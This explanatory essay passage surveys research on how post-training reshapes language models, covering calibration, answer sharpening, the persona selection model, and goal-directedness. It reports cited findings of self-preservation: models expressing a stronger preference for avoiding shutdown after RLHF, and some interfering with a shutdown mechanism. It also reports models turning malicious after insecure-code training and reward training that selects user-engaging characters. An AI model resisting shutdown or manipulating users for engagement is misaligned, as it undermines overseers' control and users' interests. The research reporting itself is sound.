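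Concentrated probability hurts performance on tasks that call for unpredictability. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that post-trained models overused the number 7 when asked for random numbers and became almost fully predictable in some positions of games such as rock-paper-scissors. Base models did better at both, and at original creative writing. Models that scored higher on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

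### What the frequencies mean after post-training

Post-training also changes what we can learn from sampling a model many times. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if, among questions where 70% of its answers agree, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

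In more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to training with log loss. If a model were 70% confident in its most common answers but they were right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from them would lower its loss. Training should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict how its answers will be distributed.

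This condition fails when a model reasons before it answers, because it often can't predict its answer until it has finished reasoning. On school mathematics problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual samples gave a different answer.

Post-trained models were often overconfident. The researchers compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained on demonstrations under log loss were fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on human preferences was not. A calculation shows why reward has this effect. Suppose that for some type of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and the model can't tell which case it is in. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A with probability 0.7. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal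 model gives A with odds of (0.7/0.3) × e⁴, or about 127 to 1. It then gives A in 99% of samples but is right only 70% of the time.

After reward training, the model still has the same estimate of how often A, the likelier answer, is right, but its samples no longer express that estimate, because someone who has to guess does best by always guessing A. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, separate three targets that researchers often confuse. For a coin that lands on heads 70% of the time, the first target is how often people write "heads", which may be above 70% because of habits in the training text. The second is the chance of the event itself, which a model can state as "0.7". Reward training aims at the third, the best response to a request for a prediction, which is "heads" every time.

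Reward training thus moves a model from the probability matching of the button experiments towards maximising. According to Wagner and Abend, training with log loss can do the same if the training text consists of people's best guesses, because an accurate imitator of that text would also always write "heads".

Several features of post-training add to the overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a finding that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better policy.

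Developers can partly restore the calibration of a model's stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training on suitable examples reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 34 to 14 percentage points on problems like those in training, and from 47 to 25 on other problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers left the models miscalibrated. So a post-trained model can still report a belief in words, but how well calibrated that report is depends on the training.

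### Sharpening without a reward

Some of what reward training achieves is possible without any reward. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raise the probability a base model gives each complete answer to a power α, rescale, and sample from the result. This new distribution is the optimum from the reward formula if the reward for an answer is its log probability under the base model, since p₀ × e^(ln p₀ / β) is p₀ to the power 1 + 1/β. In their tests, α = 4 worked best, which corresponds to β = 1/3.

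Sharpening whole answers differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token separately. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a model that opens with a plan 40% of the time and with a guess 60% of the time. If the plan leads to a single continuation and the guess splits evenly between two, the three complete answers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With α at 4, the planned answer gets 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴), or 61%. The matching temperature of 0.25 sharpens the openings on their own and gives the plan 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴), or 16%. The results differ because the probability of a whole answer also depends on what follows the opening.

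Nobody can calculate the sharpened distribution directly, because that would mean summing over every possible answer. Karan and Du's program instead writes a draft, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours the more probable text. It repeats this many times as the answer grows, generating about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they compared the results with those of a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems:

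| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, sharpened answers | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Lowering the temperature alone accounts for about three quarters of the improvement in mathematics, so sharpening whole answers adds less than a comparison with ordinary sampling suggests. But the sharpened samples remained varied, and when Karan and Du counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, sharpening did better than reinforcement learning, whose attempts were too similar.

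Some researchers conclude from such results that reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model's existing abilities more reliable. These experiments used small models and modest reward training, so they are weak evidence about the much heavier training of current systems.

Sharpening also improves a model's ability without making it pursue goals. The model gets better at mathematics and, in a sense, plans. Sharpening selects answers only for their probability under the base model, so it would select the same ones if their effects in the world were different. That no longer holds once someone adds an outside score to the target distribution, as some later work described in *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) does.

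### Choosing a character

Training on some prompts changes how a model responds to others, which the reward formula doesn't describe because it covers only the answers to one prompt. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that these changes come from the model's inferences about a character. The model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the resulting system behaves.

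Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, and it began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Both results make sense if training works like Bayesian inference about who the Assistant is. Suppose the prior probability that the Assistant is malicious is 0.01, and that a malicious assistant would write insecure code unasked in 50% of its replies, while a well-meaning one would do so in 1%. One such reply raises the probability of malice to 0.34. If the user asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would probably write it, so the probability stays near 0.01.

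If all post-training worked this way, the result would still be a predictor, only with different beliefs about whom it was predicting. The argument that the model itself pursues nothing would then apply to chatbots almost unchanged. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues proposed that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty could be a way of conditioning a predictive model, but they were unsure whether RLHF models would remain predictors. Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't quite support the view that fine-tuning is just conditioning.

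They describe a range of possibilities, from a model that runs the Assistant like an operating system and has no aims of its own, to an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism, a "router", that picks which character to play. A model trained to keep users engaged could learn to switch to whichever character holds a particular user's attention, even if none of the characters cares about keeping users engaged.

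The reward formula gives the same result. If each answer comes from a source, reward training reweights the sources as well as the answers:

p\*(source) ∝ p₀(source) × (average of e^(r/β) over that source's answers)

Suppose a base model would play a dull character 90% of the time and a charming one 10%, and only the charming one's answers keep the user talking, which earns a reward of 1. With β at 0.1, the trained model plays the charming character 99.96% of the time. That character may simply enjoy conversation. When a base model continued a salesperson's pitch, a defender of the argument could assign the goal of selling to the salesperson. Here we can't assign the goal of engagement to either character, because training selects for it by changing how often the model plays each one.

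### Goals in base and post-trained models

Marks and colleagues also compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model, with its base model. They used a message in which a user says that a coin flip will decide between two tasks. Heads means a harmless problem about dice, and tails means a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions that varied the tasks and which side of the coin stood for each, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The base model typically gave each side about 50%.

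An accurate predictor would give both sides equal probability, and the words are the user's, not the Assistant's. The bias is therefore the kind of error that porby expects predictive training to remove, where a forecast favours a preferred result regardless of who is speaking. Training on reward doesn't penalise this error in the same way.

The bias still has several possible explanations. The model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters. The model may also have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like. More simply, few conversations in post-training may go on to a harmful task, which would make "heads" a reasonable forecast for conversations of this kind. Repeating the test with harmless tasks that the model dislikes would help rule out this last explanation.

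In most other settings outside a conversation, post-trained models behave much like base models. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued with what looked like the rest of a computer file. This counts against a hidden agent that pursues its own aims in every context. One exception to the base-like behavior is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given the first lines of instructions for making anthrax, again without chat formatting.

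Most other studies of goals in language models don't compare the two kinds of model so directly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models kept roughly the same ranking across four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a stable property of the model, not just an effect of the prompt. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Perez and colleagues that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more RLHF training. It also cites a 2026 evaluation in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task, but cautions that choosing to keep running in such a test doesn't demonstrate a self-preservation motive.

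These results could all come from a character with goals. But reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters to draw on. For example, networks that start from random weights can learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human games. Marks and colleagues think much heavier post-training could also give language models goals that don't belong to a character. They add that their account did not seem to become worse at predicting assistants' behaviour during 2025, although developers greatly increased post-training that year.
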